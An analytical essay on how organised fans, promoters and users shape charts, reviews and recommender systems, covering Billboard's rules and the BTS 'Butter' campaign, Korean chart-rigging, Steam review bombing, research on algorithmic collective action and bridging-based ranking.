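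In the United States, the data company Luminate supplies the figures for Billboard's charts. Luminate's *About the Charts* states that if a tactic, event or type of transaction is not covered by the rules, "it's not eligible." Luminate and Billboard review the rules about every three months, and Billboard makes the final decision. They don't have to show that a new tactic distorted anything, because it doesn't count until they approve it. The full rules are behind a login, so an ordinary fan may struggle to find out which purchases qualify.

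Strict eligibility rules can also exclude ordinary buyers. A chart that leaves out real customers misleads its readers, as does one that counts some customers four times. Mixmag's *Physical Bandcamp sales no longer excluded from UK chart rankings* reports that the UK charts used to count a record bought through Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners, only if the buyer also bought the album digitally. A distributor's representative told the magazine that "the fans were there and the purchases were real".

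### BTS and the Hot 100

Billboard's Hot 100 ranks singles in the United States by a weighted mix of streams, radio airplay and sales. Most hits get most of their points from streams, but a purchase earns far more points than a play, so organised buying can be very effective. In 2020 Ariana Grande and Justin Bieber kept the rapper 6ix9ine from number one with a charity single. Complete Music Update reported that they had sold a signed CD of it only in the last 24 hours before the chart's deadline. Each buyer could get up to four copies, the most that Billboard would count from one person.

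The argument intensified in the summer of 2021. The South Korean group BTS released "Butter" on 21 May, and it spent seven consecutive weeks at number one. On the chart dated 24 July, the group's next single, "Permission to Dance", replaced it with 140,100 sales, and "Butter" dropped to seventh. A week later the two songs swapped places, with "Butter" passing Olivia Rodrigo's "Good 4 U", which had been second when "Butter" fell. The Korea Times (2021) counted a combined ten weeks at number one for the two BTS songs.

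Some of Rodrigo's and Dua Lipa's fans called this cheating. One wrote that BTS had no support from the general public, and that "a real smash" depends on it. Billboard examined the charge that August in a cover story, *Inside the Business of BTS*. The story described how the group's fans, known as ARMY, used PayPal to pool money from around the world for purchases that would count as US sales. Some organisers reimbursed other fans for what they bought. On 5 August one organiser announced that they had enough money for 448 sets of copies and asked fans to send requests.

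The record company released several versions of the song for fans to buy. In *BTS and ARMY are playing fair to conquer Billboard chart* (Dong, 2021), the chart analyst Chris Molanphy describes a "Hotter" remix in the second week and "Cooler" and "Sweeter" versions in the third, each costing 69 cents instead of the usual $1.29. A version of the download with a different cover image followed around the fifth week, and fans bought that too. Billboard counted six digital versions and two physical ones. Its sources said that most of the sales behind the song's July success came through the group's own online shop, which did not recognise earlier purchases or limit how many copies a fan could buy.

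By Molanphy's figures, "Butter" had sold 1.1 million downloads, while "Good 4 U" had sold fewer than 100,000. But "Good 4 U" was getting between 26 million and 32 million US streams in a typical July week, and "Butter" had 9 million in the last week of the month. Nobody has published the number of people who bought "Butter", but if each had bought all six digital versions once, 1.1 million downloads would represent about 183,000 buyers.

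Molanphy defended the fans but thought their purchases exaggerated how fast the group's US audience was growing. He considered it fair for them to buy every remix as long as they didn't use bots or fake purchases, but he pointed out that someone who buys the same song every week for six weeks is still only one fan. This is the most persuasive version of the view because he criticises the number without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

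Streaming and radio figures aren't a neutral measure of public support, though. Molanphy thought fans who owned the download had little reason to stream the song, so its streams understated how much people listened to it. Radio play depends on what programmers choose. Stephanie Choi, who teaches at New York University, told Dong that US stations had ignored the group's earlier Korean songs, and attributed the lack of airplay to racism. If she is right, the general public that rival fans cited had heard less of BTS for reasons unrelated to taste.

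The pooled money is harder to defend, because if fans abroad pay for purchases in the United States, a chart of US listening records enthusiasm from somewhere else. The UK's chart rules list multiple transactions "on behalf of other persons" as a breach, and New Zealand's also list the inclusion of sales to consumers overseas. Billboard told readers that it would not count sales that an act or its label had paid for, but that description did not cover fans who paid for other fans.

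RM, the leader of BTS, called the accusation "a fair question". If Billboard was debating what a number one should represent, he replied, "it's up to them to change the rules" and give streaming more weight. He doubted it was right to attack the group or its fans for winning through sales, and thought a K-pop boy band with loyal fans made an easy target. He was placing the responsibility with Billboard, which wrote the formula and decided how much a 69-cent download counted. The fans had responded to those published incentives.

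Billboard did change its rules, though it began with purchases. From January 2022 it counted only one digital sale of a song or album per customer per week, according to International Business Times' *Billboard Introduces New Rules For Its Charts; BTS ARMY Reacts*. The limit didn't apply to physical records. In March 2025 news emerged of a longer set of changes, which Whiskey Riff listed:

| Rule | What it mainly limits |
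|---|---|
| Buyers must redeem digital albums from artists' shops and pass a test that screens out bots | Automated or unused purchases |
| Shops must supply tracking and location data for physical shipments outside normal sales trends | False or disguised sales |
| A CD or cassette album must cost at least $7.99, and a vinyl album $15.99 | Very cheap copies sold for chart points |
| An album may have only four digital versions exclusive to artists' shops, over its whole life | Repeat buying by real fans |

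The first two rules make sense even if fraud is the only concern. The other two also apply to genuine sales, which makes sense only if a real purchase can still give a false impression. American Songwriter's *How Billboard Aims to Stop Chart Manipulation With New Rules* argued that tactics such as releasing extra versions had helped keep the biggest artists on top.

Fans learn these limits quickly. P1source's *Billboard Guide*, an undated set of instructions apparently written by fans, tells readers to buy one digital copy and up to four physical copies of each album version. The rules have reduced each person's contribution, but they hardly affect coordination. If 1,000 fans each buy one copy on the day an organiser chooses, all 1,000 sales count, even though a radio programmer may learn very little from them about anyone outside the fan club.

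### Mass streaming and chart-rigging in South Korea

South Korea's streaming services used to make organised listening even more rewarding, because their main charts updated every hour. Fans of pop groups held mass streaming sessions, often overnight, when fewer plays could move a song up the chart. Promoters had a financial reason to produce the same effect. Koreans call paid chart-rigging *sajaegi*, a word for hoarding that once described labels buying up their own records.

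In April 2018 "Pass", a ballad by a little-known singer named Nilo, reached number one in the middle of the night on Melon, then South Korea's leading music service, overtaking songs by the established groups EXO-CBX and Twice. Many listeners suspected *sajaegi* (chart manipulation), partly because they had come to expect mass streaming by organised fans to dominate the chart at night, and Nilo had no visible fan club. His agency attributed the song's rise to its promotion on Facebook. Shaun's "Way Back Home" attracted similar suspicions that July.

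The culture ministry examined data from the streaming services and announced in early 2019 that it could not determine whether anyone had rigged the charts for the two songs. Korean law on *sajaegi* targets people in the music business who improperly buy recordings, or get others to buy them, to raise sales, not fans who stream their favourite song. But to apply that distinction, investigators have to know who was behind the plays, and the listening data had not shown this.

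Criminal investigators could obtain other evidence. In March 2024, prosecutors in Seoul charged 11 people with using about 500 virtual computers and more than 1,600 people's personal details to play 15 songs some 1.7 million times between late 2018 and late 2019. The charges concern plays made under false identities, which even the most generous defender of fan campaigns would exclude from a ranking.

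Melon had already reduced the reward for repetition. In July 2020 it replaced the real-time chart with one that counted each listener once per song over 24 hours, so a fan who played a song all night contributed the same as someone who heard it once. This reduced the effect of both mass streaming and *sajaegi* without Melon having to tell them apart. It did less about people who controlled many accounts, because each account could still count once. In August 2021 Melon introduced a new main chart that took half of its daytime score from the most recent hour, so timing mattered more again.

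### China's ban on celebrity lists

Until 2021, the Chinese social network Weibo ranked celebrities by points that fans earned for them through daily check-ins and posts. In July 2019, someone on another site asked why tickets for the singer Jay Chou were so hard to get when his Weibo figures were so poor. Chou had been a star for almost two decades, and many of his fans were adults who had never taken part in the rankings. They learned how the points worked and within days lifted him above Cai Xukun, a young singer whose fans usually kept him on top.

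Chou's popularity can hardly have changed much in those few days, but his fans' willingness to do the work did. This is about as close to an experiment as a public ranking is likely to provide, and it suggests that the list had mostly been measuring that willingness all along.

The Chinese authorities intervened two years later. In May 2021 a video spread of people pouring away a milk drink. Fans had bought the bottles for the codes in the caps, which they used to vote for contestants on a television talent show. Weibo removed its celebrity list on 6 August. On 27 August the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, ordered platforms to abolish all rankings of individual celebrities. Platforms could keep charts of songs, films and other works, but had to give less weight to check-ins, likes and comments and more to professional assessment. They could no longer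 rank fans by how much they had bought. Around the same time the streaming service QQ Music limited each account to one copy of a digital album.

The government imposed the ban as part of a wider campaign against fan culture, complaining of abuse between rival fan groups and of pressure on children to spend money. Accuracy was not its main concern, so the ban provides little evidence that removing organised demand gives the public better information. Abolishing a list stops it from misleading people, but also deprives them of whatever it revealed.

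### Reviews by people who own the game

A version of this problem arises on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, where the participants are paying customers. Steam displays the share of a game's reviews that are positive, and only people who have the game in their account can post a review. Owners sometimes organise bursts of bad reviews over something the developer has said or done, which is known as review bombing. In March 2019 Valve, which runs Steam, announced that it would leave some of these bursts out of the score.

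Valve's software flags unusual review activity to a team of employees, who find out what the reviewers are angry about. If the team concludes that the issue is unrelated to whether future buyers will enjoy the game, it marks the period as off-topic, and Steam leaves all reviews from that period out of the score. The reviews remain visible, and users can change a setting to include them in the score they see.

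In an early case, from April 2019, the publisher of the *Borderlands* series announced that the third game would at first be sold for PC only through a rival shop, and owners of the earlier games protested with negative reviews on Steam. Valve marked the reviews of *Borderlands 2* as off-topic. The reviewers were sincerely annoyed, but the game had not changed, so the lower score would have misled buyers.

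Steam's approach is easier to justify than a chart's distortion clause because the score has a fairly definite purpose, which is to help people predict whether they will like a game. Valve observed that scores tended to return to their earlier level after a review bomb, as one would expect if the burst contained little information about the game. Valve doesn't need to estimate how many reviews people would have written without a campaign.

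Excluding off-topic reviews requires deciding what counts as relevant, which can be contentious. Valve classed complaints about anti-copying software as off-topic, while admitting that some players care about it. Those players might find the excluded reviews more useful than the rest. Valve's staff also can't read every review, so the method excludes all reviews posted during a marked period, including those about the graphics that have nothing to do with the protest.

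After the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris the same month, the publisher Ubisoft gave away *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which contains a detailed model of the cathedral, through its own shop. The game then received a burst of positive reviews on Steam. Valve left these reviews in the score because more people were also playing the game, as they might after a sale or an update. Some reviewers were surely expressing gratitude to Ubisoft, which does little to help a future buyer judge the game. But the increase in players gave Valve reason to believe that many others had returned to it.

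### Effort and spending as real demand

Fans reply, with good reason, that effort and money are themselves evidence of demand. Someone who buys four versions of a single has spent money on them, while someone who lets a playlist run may barely notice what is playing. The music journalist Maria Sherman told Dong that buying more to keep a song at number one "is simply how the charts work", and compared it to earlier fans phoning radio stations to request their favourites. Choi thought that the critics wanted listeners to remain passive, and described the fans as intelligent consumers.

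Billboard has accepted part of this reasoning. In 2020 it almost entirely stopped counting albums sold in bundles with other goods. It later readmitted some of them as "fan packs", citing research that fans want to support artists by buying more than one item at once (Complete Music Update, 2023). An album could have two such packs, each with a physical copy and another physical item, such as a T-shirt. The buyer may want the shirt more than the record, but Billboard decided that the sale still reflected a real relationship with the artist.

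Whether the fans' spending misleads anyone depends on who is reading the chart. A shop deciding how many records to order needs to know how many copies people will buy, so a fan who wants four counts as four sales. A radio programmer wants to know how many listeners would enjoy the song, so the same fan counts once. The charge of distortion is much stronger when compilers present a count of transactions as a measure of general popularity. They could answer much of that charge, without penalising enthusiastic fans, by publishing the number of buyers or listeners beside the total.

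The fans' reply also works better for some actions than for others. Buying a record costs money, but playing a song overnight on a muted phone costs almost nothing, and there may be no listener. When one fan pays for another's copy, the purchase is evidence of the first fan's devotion, but the chart counts it as the second fan's.

When YouTube announced its January 2026 withdrawal from Billboard's US charts, it wrote that "every fan matters and every play should count". It objected that giving less weight to ad-supported streams undervalues fans without a subscription, and added that streaming now brings in 84% of US recorded music revenue.

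Those two principles lead to different charts. Someone who plays a video fifty times should count no more than someone who plays it once if every fan matters equally, but should have fifty times the influence if every play does. YouTube's complaint about subscriptions is persuasive, since a non-subscriber can like a song just as much as a subscriber, but it did not address limits on repeated listening.

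Some of the compilers who object that fans' spending distorts popularity also weight listening by money. ARIA bases its rates for converting streams into album sales on the average income from streams relative to downloads. A subscriber's play therefore counts for more partly because it earns more, which has little to do with how many people like the song. The dispute has left a larger gap in the data in the United States, where plays on YouTube no longer count towards Billboard's charts, whether they come from organised fans or from people who just like the song.

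## The view that coordinated users are taking legitimate part

Defenders of collective action doubt an assumption made by chart compilers who discount a fan club's streams, that without those streams the chart would show what the public likes. Labels pay for advertising, platforms choose the weights in their formulas, and recommenders send listeners towards songs that are already popular. On this view, organised users add one more influence to a ranking that was never neutral, and they have as much right to do so as a marketing department.

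In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) trained a recommender developed by the streaming service Deezer on Spotify playlists, and 80% of its recommendations went to 10% of the artists. It recommended songs that were already common in the playlists about 1.8 times as often as their share of the playlists would suggest, while many rare songs never came up. By one estimate they cite, radio is even more unequal, with the top 1% of new releases receiving 99.99% of plays.

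Unequal attention also affects what people choose to post. Nate, who makes videos for BookTok, TikTok's community of readers, told The Bookseller that his posts about niche books got very few views and his posts about popular books got thousands, so he posted less about niche books.

Users and artists have few other ways to object. More than 28,000 artists signed a petition from a campaign called Justice at Spotify, but a petition works only if the company agrees to it. Users don't need the company's permission to change what they play, like or save, and doing so changes the data the recommender learns from. One person's plays make almost no difference, so users have to organise.

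This argument is as much about who has power over rankings as about whether rankings are accurate. Defenders can accept that an organised group's plays make a song look more popular with other listeners than it is, and reply that advertising campaigns do the same.

### Hashtags, rally tickets and BookTok

In early June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, fans of Korean pop music (K-pop) filled hashtags such as #WhiteLivesMatter with clips of their favourite singers. People had often used these hashtags to criticise the Black Lives Matter movement, and Global News reported that the fans were trying to drown them out. According to DW's *K-pop's fans get political*, fans also sent clips to police apps aimed at the protesters.

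Anyone who opened #WhiteLivesMatter to read attacks on the protests found K-pop singers instead. But a trending list measures how many people use a phrase, whether or not they agree with it, so the fans also made the hashtag trend. Inter Press Service's *Black K-pop fans continue to face racism online* points out that this gave the hashtag a larger audience, and quotes someone who imagined Black users opening Twitter and seeing it first.

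It was also unclear whose views the fans were expressing. BTS announced its support for Black Lives Matter on 4 June, along with a $1 million donation, and its fans raised the same amount in 25 hours, according to Reuters' *How BTS ARMY raised $1 million for Black Lives Matter*. *Belief Alignment vs Opinion Leadership* (2025) raises the question of whether such fans acted on their own beliefs or followed their idols. Tuccillo's *K-pop fans troll #WhiteLivesMatter hashtag with anti-racist posts* (2020) was already describing the flood of posts on 3 June, the day before the announcement, which is some evidence that the fans who posted weren't just following BTS. The donations don't show whether a fan gave because BTS had given or had supported the movement for years.

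K-pop fans also took part in the effort against Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa later that month, according to *Parasocial diffusion* (2021). Trump's campaign manager announced more than a million ticket requests for an arena with 19,000 seats, but fewer than 6,200 people came. Insincere requests may explain why the campaign expected a huge crowd, though not why so few of Trump's supporters turned up.

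In *#TulsaFlop*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2020) examined how TikTok helped spread the idea of reserving tickets and staying away. They compared 619 videos that encouraged this with other videos by the same 616 users. The median play count was 292 for the Tulsa videos and 155 for the others. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers made a Tulsa video that got more than two million plays, though none of the user's other videos had passed 100,000.

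TikTok does not seem to have favoured the Tulsa videos, which had no statistically significant advantage once the researchers accounted for likes, comments, shares, video length and followers. Plays were much more closely related to likes (a correlation of 0.86) than to the number of followers (0.48), which supports the idea that unknown users can reach a large audience if viewers respond well. However, videos with more plays also have more chances to collect likes, so the correlation does not establish which came first. Some of the engagement was also organised, since a few videos asked viewers to like, comment or copy the link to help the video spread.

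Bandy and Diakopoulos regard this kind of amplification as democratic in one respect, because anyone's video can become popular. But the top 1% of videos in their data received 76% of all plays, and TikTok alone controls the algorithm. The Tulsa campaign is also an awkward example for defenders of collective action, because the people who liked the videos may have been sincere, but they reserved seats they did not intend to use.

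BookTok is a more sympathetic case. Axios' *The power of "Bookstagram" and "Booktok" for writers of color* (2022) credits book videos and posts with helping readers find writers of colour, but Huck's *The fight to amplify Black stories on BookTok* reports that white authors had received most of the benefit. In a video with more than 116,500 likes, a user called Tania criticised BookTok for repeatedly discussing the same white authors and directed readers to #BlackBookTok. Some readers also interacted with posts about marginalised authors so that TikTok would show those posts to other people.

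*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of social media, streaming and music platforms. Twenty had interacted with something to push it into other people's feeds, 20 had avoided interacting with something to keep it out, and 32 had done at least one of the two. Most of those who boosted content wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a stranger's fundraising video. Among those who held back, eight wanted to limit content they considered harmful and seven mentioned politics.

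The survey was small, drew its participants from a website that recruits people for research, and covered individual acts rather than organised campaigns. Even so, it suggests that quite a few users sometimes treat a like as a recommendation to strangers. A system that treats every like as a record of personal taste will misclassify these likes, even when there is no organised campaign.

### Sixty playlists

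In 2023 Moritz Hardt and three colleagues introduced a formal theory of these campaigns, which they called algorithmic collective action. In this theory, a collective is a group of users who agree on how to act to change a system's output. Its members control a small share of the data the system learns from, and Hardt's team examined how large that share has to be to change the output. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original model had a single group and that Hardt's team tested it on language models that classify text.

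The idea grew out of earlier work on "data leverage", which treats users' data as something they can withhold or alter to put pressure on a company. *Crowding Out The Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the much older free-rider problem in social science, where people are tempted to let others do the work and still enjoy the result. Technically, a collective does much the same thing as an attacker who poisons training data. The two differ in who acts and why, which the data doesn't show.

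Baumann and Mendler-Dünner applied the theory to music. Their collective consists of fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. Each fan controls one playlist and adds the song to it once. The service's recommender takes the first few songs of a playlist and suggests what should come next. It learns from existing playlists, so a song scores highly after a sequence if it has often followed similar ones.

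If *α* is the share of playlists that the collective controls and *S*(*α*) is the share of all playlists for which the service then recommends the song, the amplification is

(*S*(*α*) − *S*(0)) / *α*

*S*(0) is the share that would have received the song anyway, which is zero for a song that nobody has put in a playlist. An amplification of 1 means the service recommends the song in proportion to its presence in the data. If 60 playlists in a million contain the song (0.006%) and the amplification is 25, the service will recommend it for 0.15% of playlists.

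Placement matters because the service recommends only a fixed number of songs for each playlist, and a song that just misses the list isn't recommended at all. Fans who put the song in arbitrary places associate it weakly with thousands of different sequences, and it may not reach the list for any of them. They do better to concentrate on sequences where one more example could get the song onto the list.

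Fans can promote a new song by putting it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. Suppose a rare song appears in only two playlists, and a fan inserts the new song after it in one of them. The new song then makes up half of the recommender's examples of what follows the rare song. If the fan inserted it after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists, it would be one example among 10,000. Close to half of the tracks in the Spotify data occur only once, so fans have many rare songs to choose from.

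Larger groups can do the opposite and place the song just before the most popular song that their playlists share. The sequences before the same hit tend to be similar, so the fans' edits reinforce one another. This method began to work once the collective controlled about 0.1% of the playlists.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested both methods by training the Deezer recommender on a public set of one million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017, some of which they had edited. They report that groups with as few as 60 playlists could reach an amplification of up to 25, but their detailed results show that peak for a group with 0.025% of the playlists, or about 250. The song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often. Small groups' success depended almost entirely on where they placed the song. When 200 fans put it in random positions, the model never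 recommended it. Putting it first, second, fourth or sixth in every playlist also failed, even with 2,000 fans.

The rare-song method produced the first three rows of the table below, and the popular-song method produced the last row. The final column is the collective's share multiplied by its amplification.

| Playlists edited | Amplification | Playlists for which the service recommends the song |
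|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 2.1% |
| 20,000 | about 10 | about 20% |

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents the technique as a way to make recommendations fairer to emerging artists, but it would do so only if established artists' fans did not use it too. Each playlist adds fewer recommendations as the group grows, but the total still rises. A newcomer with 200 loyal fans gets more recommendations per fan, while a star who can mobilise 20,000 gets about forty times as many in total.

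The effect on everyone else was small. Even when the collective controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced a song that the listener would probably have wanted. The lost recommendations came from songs at all levels of popularity, with no sign that any one artist suffered badly. Members of the collective got recommendations as good as the ones they had before.

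These results come from a simulation with no real listeners. To know which songs are rare, fans would also need figures for the whole service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected the play counts that Spotify displays publicly as a substitute. With these, a collective controlling 1% of playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification that complete information would have allowed, and one controlling 0.1% achieved about half. Somebody would still have to gather the numbers and tell each fan where to put the song, perhaps through an app, which the researchers did not build.

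### One edit per playlist

The researchers also imposed what they call an authenticity constraint. A fan may make no more than one edit to a playlist, such as adding a song. They measure edits by Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Attackers who poison recommenders usually make larger changes or create fake users, so the constraint excludes most of their methods. It also keeps the playlist pleasant to listen to, which makes fans more likely to take part.

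The constraint limits the size of the change, whatever the motive. A record label could pay 60 people to add one song each, and every playlist would meet it. So would the playlists of a fan who had never listened to the song. "Authentic" therefore means something different here than in platforms' rules, which concern who is acting and for whom. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use these methods to increase their lead, and that someone who controls many playlists could use them for private gain.

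Keeping edits small still helps a platform by limiting the damage to each playlist. But 60 small edits had a measurable effect, so a rule that restricted edits would not stop a paid campaign or distinguish it from a fan club's.

### Restoring minority tastes

Fedorova and colleagues make a stronger argument for collective action, because in their model it gives some users better recommendations without making anyone else's worse. They model collaborative filtering, in which a system describes each user and item with a short list of numbers. These lists cannot capture every pattern in people's tastes, so the system keeps the patterns that account for most of the data and drops the rest, a technique known as low-rank approximation. If a small group likes things that nobody else does, its pattern is among the first to be dropped.

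Suppose, for example, that 25 popular books each have 100 readers who like only that book, and one obscure book has four such readers. Everyone gives their favourite a 1 and everything else a 0. The weight of a pattern, called its singular value, is then the square root of the number of readers behind it, so each popular book has a weight of 10 and the obscure book has a weight of 2. If the system can keep only patterns with a weight above 4, it predicts that nobody likes the obscure book and recommends popular books to the four readers who don't want them.

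Now suppose that 50 of the mainstream readers, two from each popular book's audience, decide to help by giving the obscure book a rating of 0.6. Its weight rises to roughly

√(50 × 0.6² + 4) = √22 ≈ 4.7

which is above the cut-off. The system now keeps the pattern and recommends the obscure book to the four readers who like it. The 50 helpers still get their own favourites, because 1 is more than 0.6.

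In this example, the false rating, which the researchers call *η*, has to fall between about 0.5 and 1. If the helpers had chosen 0.3, the weight would have reached only about 2.9 and nothing would have changed. If they had chosen more than 1, the system would have ranked the obscure book as their favourite and recommended it to them. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a useful range exists under certain conditions and give an algorithm for finding a rating within it. The algorithm tolerates some error, but it needs estimates of how much the platform can learn and how strong the majority's tastes are, which ordinary readers would struggle to obtain.

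The platform can also gain, whether its goal is accurate recommendations or engagement. It now serves four more readers well, and the helpers have raised engagement, which the model defines as the sum of all ratings. The engagement gain is weak evidence about real platforms, where an insincere rating may not lead to more time spent or more advertising sold.

The benefit depends on the four readers. The example assumes that they exist and that the helpers know which book they want. A promoter could persuade 50 people to give the same ratings to a book without caring whether anyone wanted to read it. The model also assumes that majority and minority tastes barely overlap, although the researchers extend some of their results to cases that relax this assumption.

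To test the idea on realistic data, they used records from Goodreads, a website where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on 85,238 users' histories to choose, from four books, two that a given user would want to add to their shelf. With unaltered data, the model chose at least one correct book 98.8% of the time, but it tended to pass over niche books when popular ones were available. They then selected ten young-adult authors whose books the model often overlooked, and altered the training data to look as if 80% of the readers of the most popular books had each added one of the ten authors' new books and interacted with some of the authors' earlier work.

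Results for the ten authors improved sharply. Before the simulated campaign, the model recommended a book by Edwidge Danticat to 7% of the test users who had shelved it, when the alternatives came from popular authors. After the campaign, it recommended the book to 93%. Allan Stratton's figure rose from 10% to as much as 100%, while overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

These figures cover only 10 to 26 test users per author, all of whom wanted the book, so a model that recommended Danticat to everybody would score perfectly on this measure. The small fall in overall accuracy is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the ten books rarely appeared among the wrong answers.

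The size of the collective is a bigger problem. No BookTok campaign could realistically recruit four out of five readers of the most popular books. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed too because the effect was so large, but the cost of training more models kept them from testing many sizes. The playlist experiment is better evidence that small groups can matter, though it measured a song's exposure and not whether there were neglected listeners who wanted to hear it.

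### Forty users and the "Not Interested" button

In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) studied a collective that made recommendations worse. They experimented with a recently proposed type of recommender that is meant to limit how much unwanted content people see. Users press a "Not Interested" button, and the system estimates how likely each user is to reject each item. It removes items whose estimated risk of rejection is above a threshold, and often replaces them with items the user has already seen and not rejected. The threshold is the same for everybody, and strict enough to keep the average share of rejected items below a chosen limit.

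A shared threshold gives a few determined users a lot of influence. Suppose the limit on the average rejection rate is 2%, and 1% of users reject everything they see. Those users alone add one percentage point to the average, so the system has to bring everyone else's rate down to about 1%. It does this by tightening the threshold for all users, including those who were already satisfied.

The researchers simulated this with data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform. Genuine use of the button there is extremely rare, so any organised use stands out. A collective of about 40 people, or 1% of the users in the sample used to set the threshold, rejected no more than 1% of the videos they saw. This reduced the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, a standard score that rewards placing relevant items near the top. When members rejected 10% of what they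 saw, up to 80% of the videos recommended to other people were ones they had already seen.

To cause the worst case, members have to reject the videos the system rates safest, because it removes those last and keeps tightening the threshold in the meantime. This requires inside knowledge, since outsiders can't see the risk estimates. When a smaller collective, with 0.2% of users, rejected a tenth of what it saw, quality fell by about 10% if members had inside knowledge and by about 2% if they chose the videos with the most likes. The second figure is probably a better guide to what an ordinary online group could do.

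The collective could not use the button to suppress a chosen subject. The researchers had members reject every video in one category, and compared the result with that of a group that rejected the same number of videos at random. The category lost no more exposure when members targeted it than when they rejected videos at random. The threshold depends on how many items users reject, not on which ones.

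This finding may not apply to other systems. De Toni and colleagues recalculated only the threshold and left the underlying recommender unchanged. If a platform also retrained its recommender on the rejections, a campaign against one subject might well reduce that subject's exposure, just as the fans' edited playlists increased one song's exposure.

The proposed safeguard gives each user a separate threshold, based only on that person's own rejections. A group that rejects everything then spoils only its own recommendations. In the simulation, this removed about 99% of the repeated videos that the strongest attack caused, and still kept unwanted content below the limit. New users have no history to calculate a threshold from, so the researchers suggest starting them with a default or borrowing a threshold from similar users. Borrowing would restore a little of the influence over other people's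 recommendations that the safeguard removes.

Separate thresholds disadvantage people who see coordination as participation. Eight respondents in Fedorova and colleagues' survey had avoided content they thought harmful so that others would see less of it. If platforms treated every signal as private, these users would lose their influence over what others see, as would saboteurs. The safeguard also doesn't work for a chart or a trending list, which has to show everyone the same thing.

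### Effects on non-members as a test

These experiments suggest that a platform could judge a campaign by its effect on users who take no part in it, without knowing why people joined. The fans in the playlist experiment would pass this test because other listeners lost very little. The readers who rescued the obscure book would also pass, since four people gained and nobody lost. The group that misused the "Not Interested" button would fail.

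This test works better on a recommender than on a chart. A chart compiler can only guess what position a song would have reached without a campaign, but an engineer can train the same model twice, with and without the group's data, and compare the recommendations that other users receive. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner did roughly this. The engineer first has to know who belongs to the group, and retraining a large model is expensive. The comparison also leaves out people who hear the song because of the campaign and then play it themselves.

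The test would not separate sincere campaigns from paid ones. If a label paid 60 people to promote a song and listeners liked it, the campaign would pass, and would deserve to if listeners' experience were all that mattered. Well-meaning people could also fail. De Toni and colleagues warn that a few users who reject many items in good faith, perhaps because they are tired of repetition, could make a shared threshold stricter for everyone. Their effect would be similar to a saboteur's, and the remedy would be the same. This may be an advantage for a platform trying to protect its recommendations, since it could correct the effect without accusing anyone.

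Deciding what counts as harm is harder. All three experiments measure the quality of recommendations by how well they match what users already chose or were known to like, but activists often want people to see something they would not have chosen. A campaign that persuaded readers to try unfamiliar authors might look like a loss of accuracy at first, even if many of those readers later came to love the books.

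Non-members can also disagree with each other. When K-pop fans flooded #WhiteLivesMatter, people who wanted to use the hashtag to attack the protests lost a place to do it, as the fans intended. Black users who saw the phrase trending were also worse off, even though they were among the people the fans meant to support. An average across all users would hide both effects, so the platform would have to decide whose experience mattered most.

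Small effects can also add up. Real platforms host many campaigns at once, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the results depend on the groups' sizes and how compatible their aims are. One fan club that takes a few recommendations from thousands of other songs does no noticeable harm to any of them. If 500 fan clubs did the same, each could pass the test on its own, but musicians without an organised following could lose much of their audience.

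## The view that rankings should reward agreement across groups

Supporters of bridging-based ranking would change how a system combines votes so that it doesn't have to judge campaigns one at a time. An item would rise when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, and further approval from one side would add very little.

Suppose 1,000 activists from one political camp agree to like the same post. The first few likes show that their camp approves, and the rest add little information. To push the post higher, the organisers would need likes from the opposing camp, whose members don't take their instructions and may well dislike the post. The score is the same whether the activists are sincere or paid, so the platform doesn't have to find out which they are. It also doesn't have to estimate where the post would have ranked without the campaign, which a chart compiler must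 do to apply a rule against distortion.

The argument is also consistent with giving correlated votes less weight as evidence. A stranger is more likely to approve of a post if two people who seldom agree both approve of it than if two people who nearly always vote alike do.

### Claims about division and claims about manipulation

Bridging was proposed mainly out of concern about division. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argued that platforms could rank posts to reduce hostility between groups. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published the report, summarises the problem as recommendation algorithms pushing people towards polarisation, and presents bridging as a remedy that requires neither more censorship nor less anonymity.

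In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) extended the idea to online consultations and citizens' assemblies. They define bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They argue that ranking by engagement rewards people for inflammatory posts, because such posts attract attention. Their simplest alternative for a feed is "diverse approval", which ranks a post that both sides like above one that only one side loves.

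Ovadya and Thorburn are cautious about how much such rankings would achieve. They call their own diagram of the social benefits speculative, and acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether digital communication has caused the rise in polarisation. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) had already made that argument against an earlier paper by Ovadya. Ovadya and Thorburn write that they want people to conduct their conflicts better, not to all believe the same things.

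The claim that such a ranking resists manipulation is separate from the claim that it reduces hostility between groups. A ranking might give organised groups no advantage and leave their members as hostile to each other as before, or it might reduce hostility while a clever group still found ways to exploit it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Bridging Systems* lists gaming by bad actors among the open questions.

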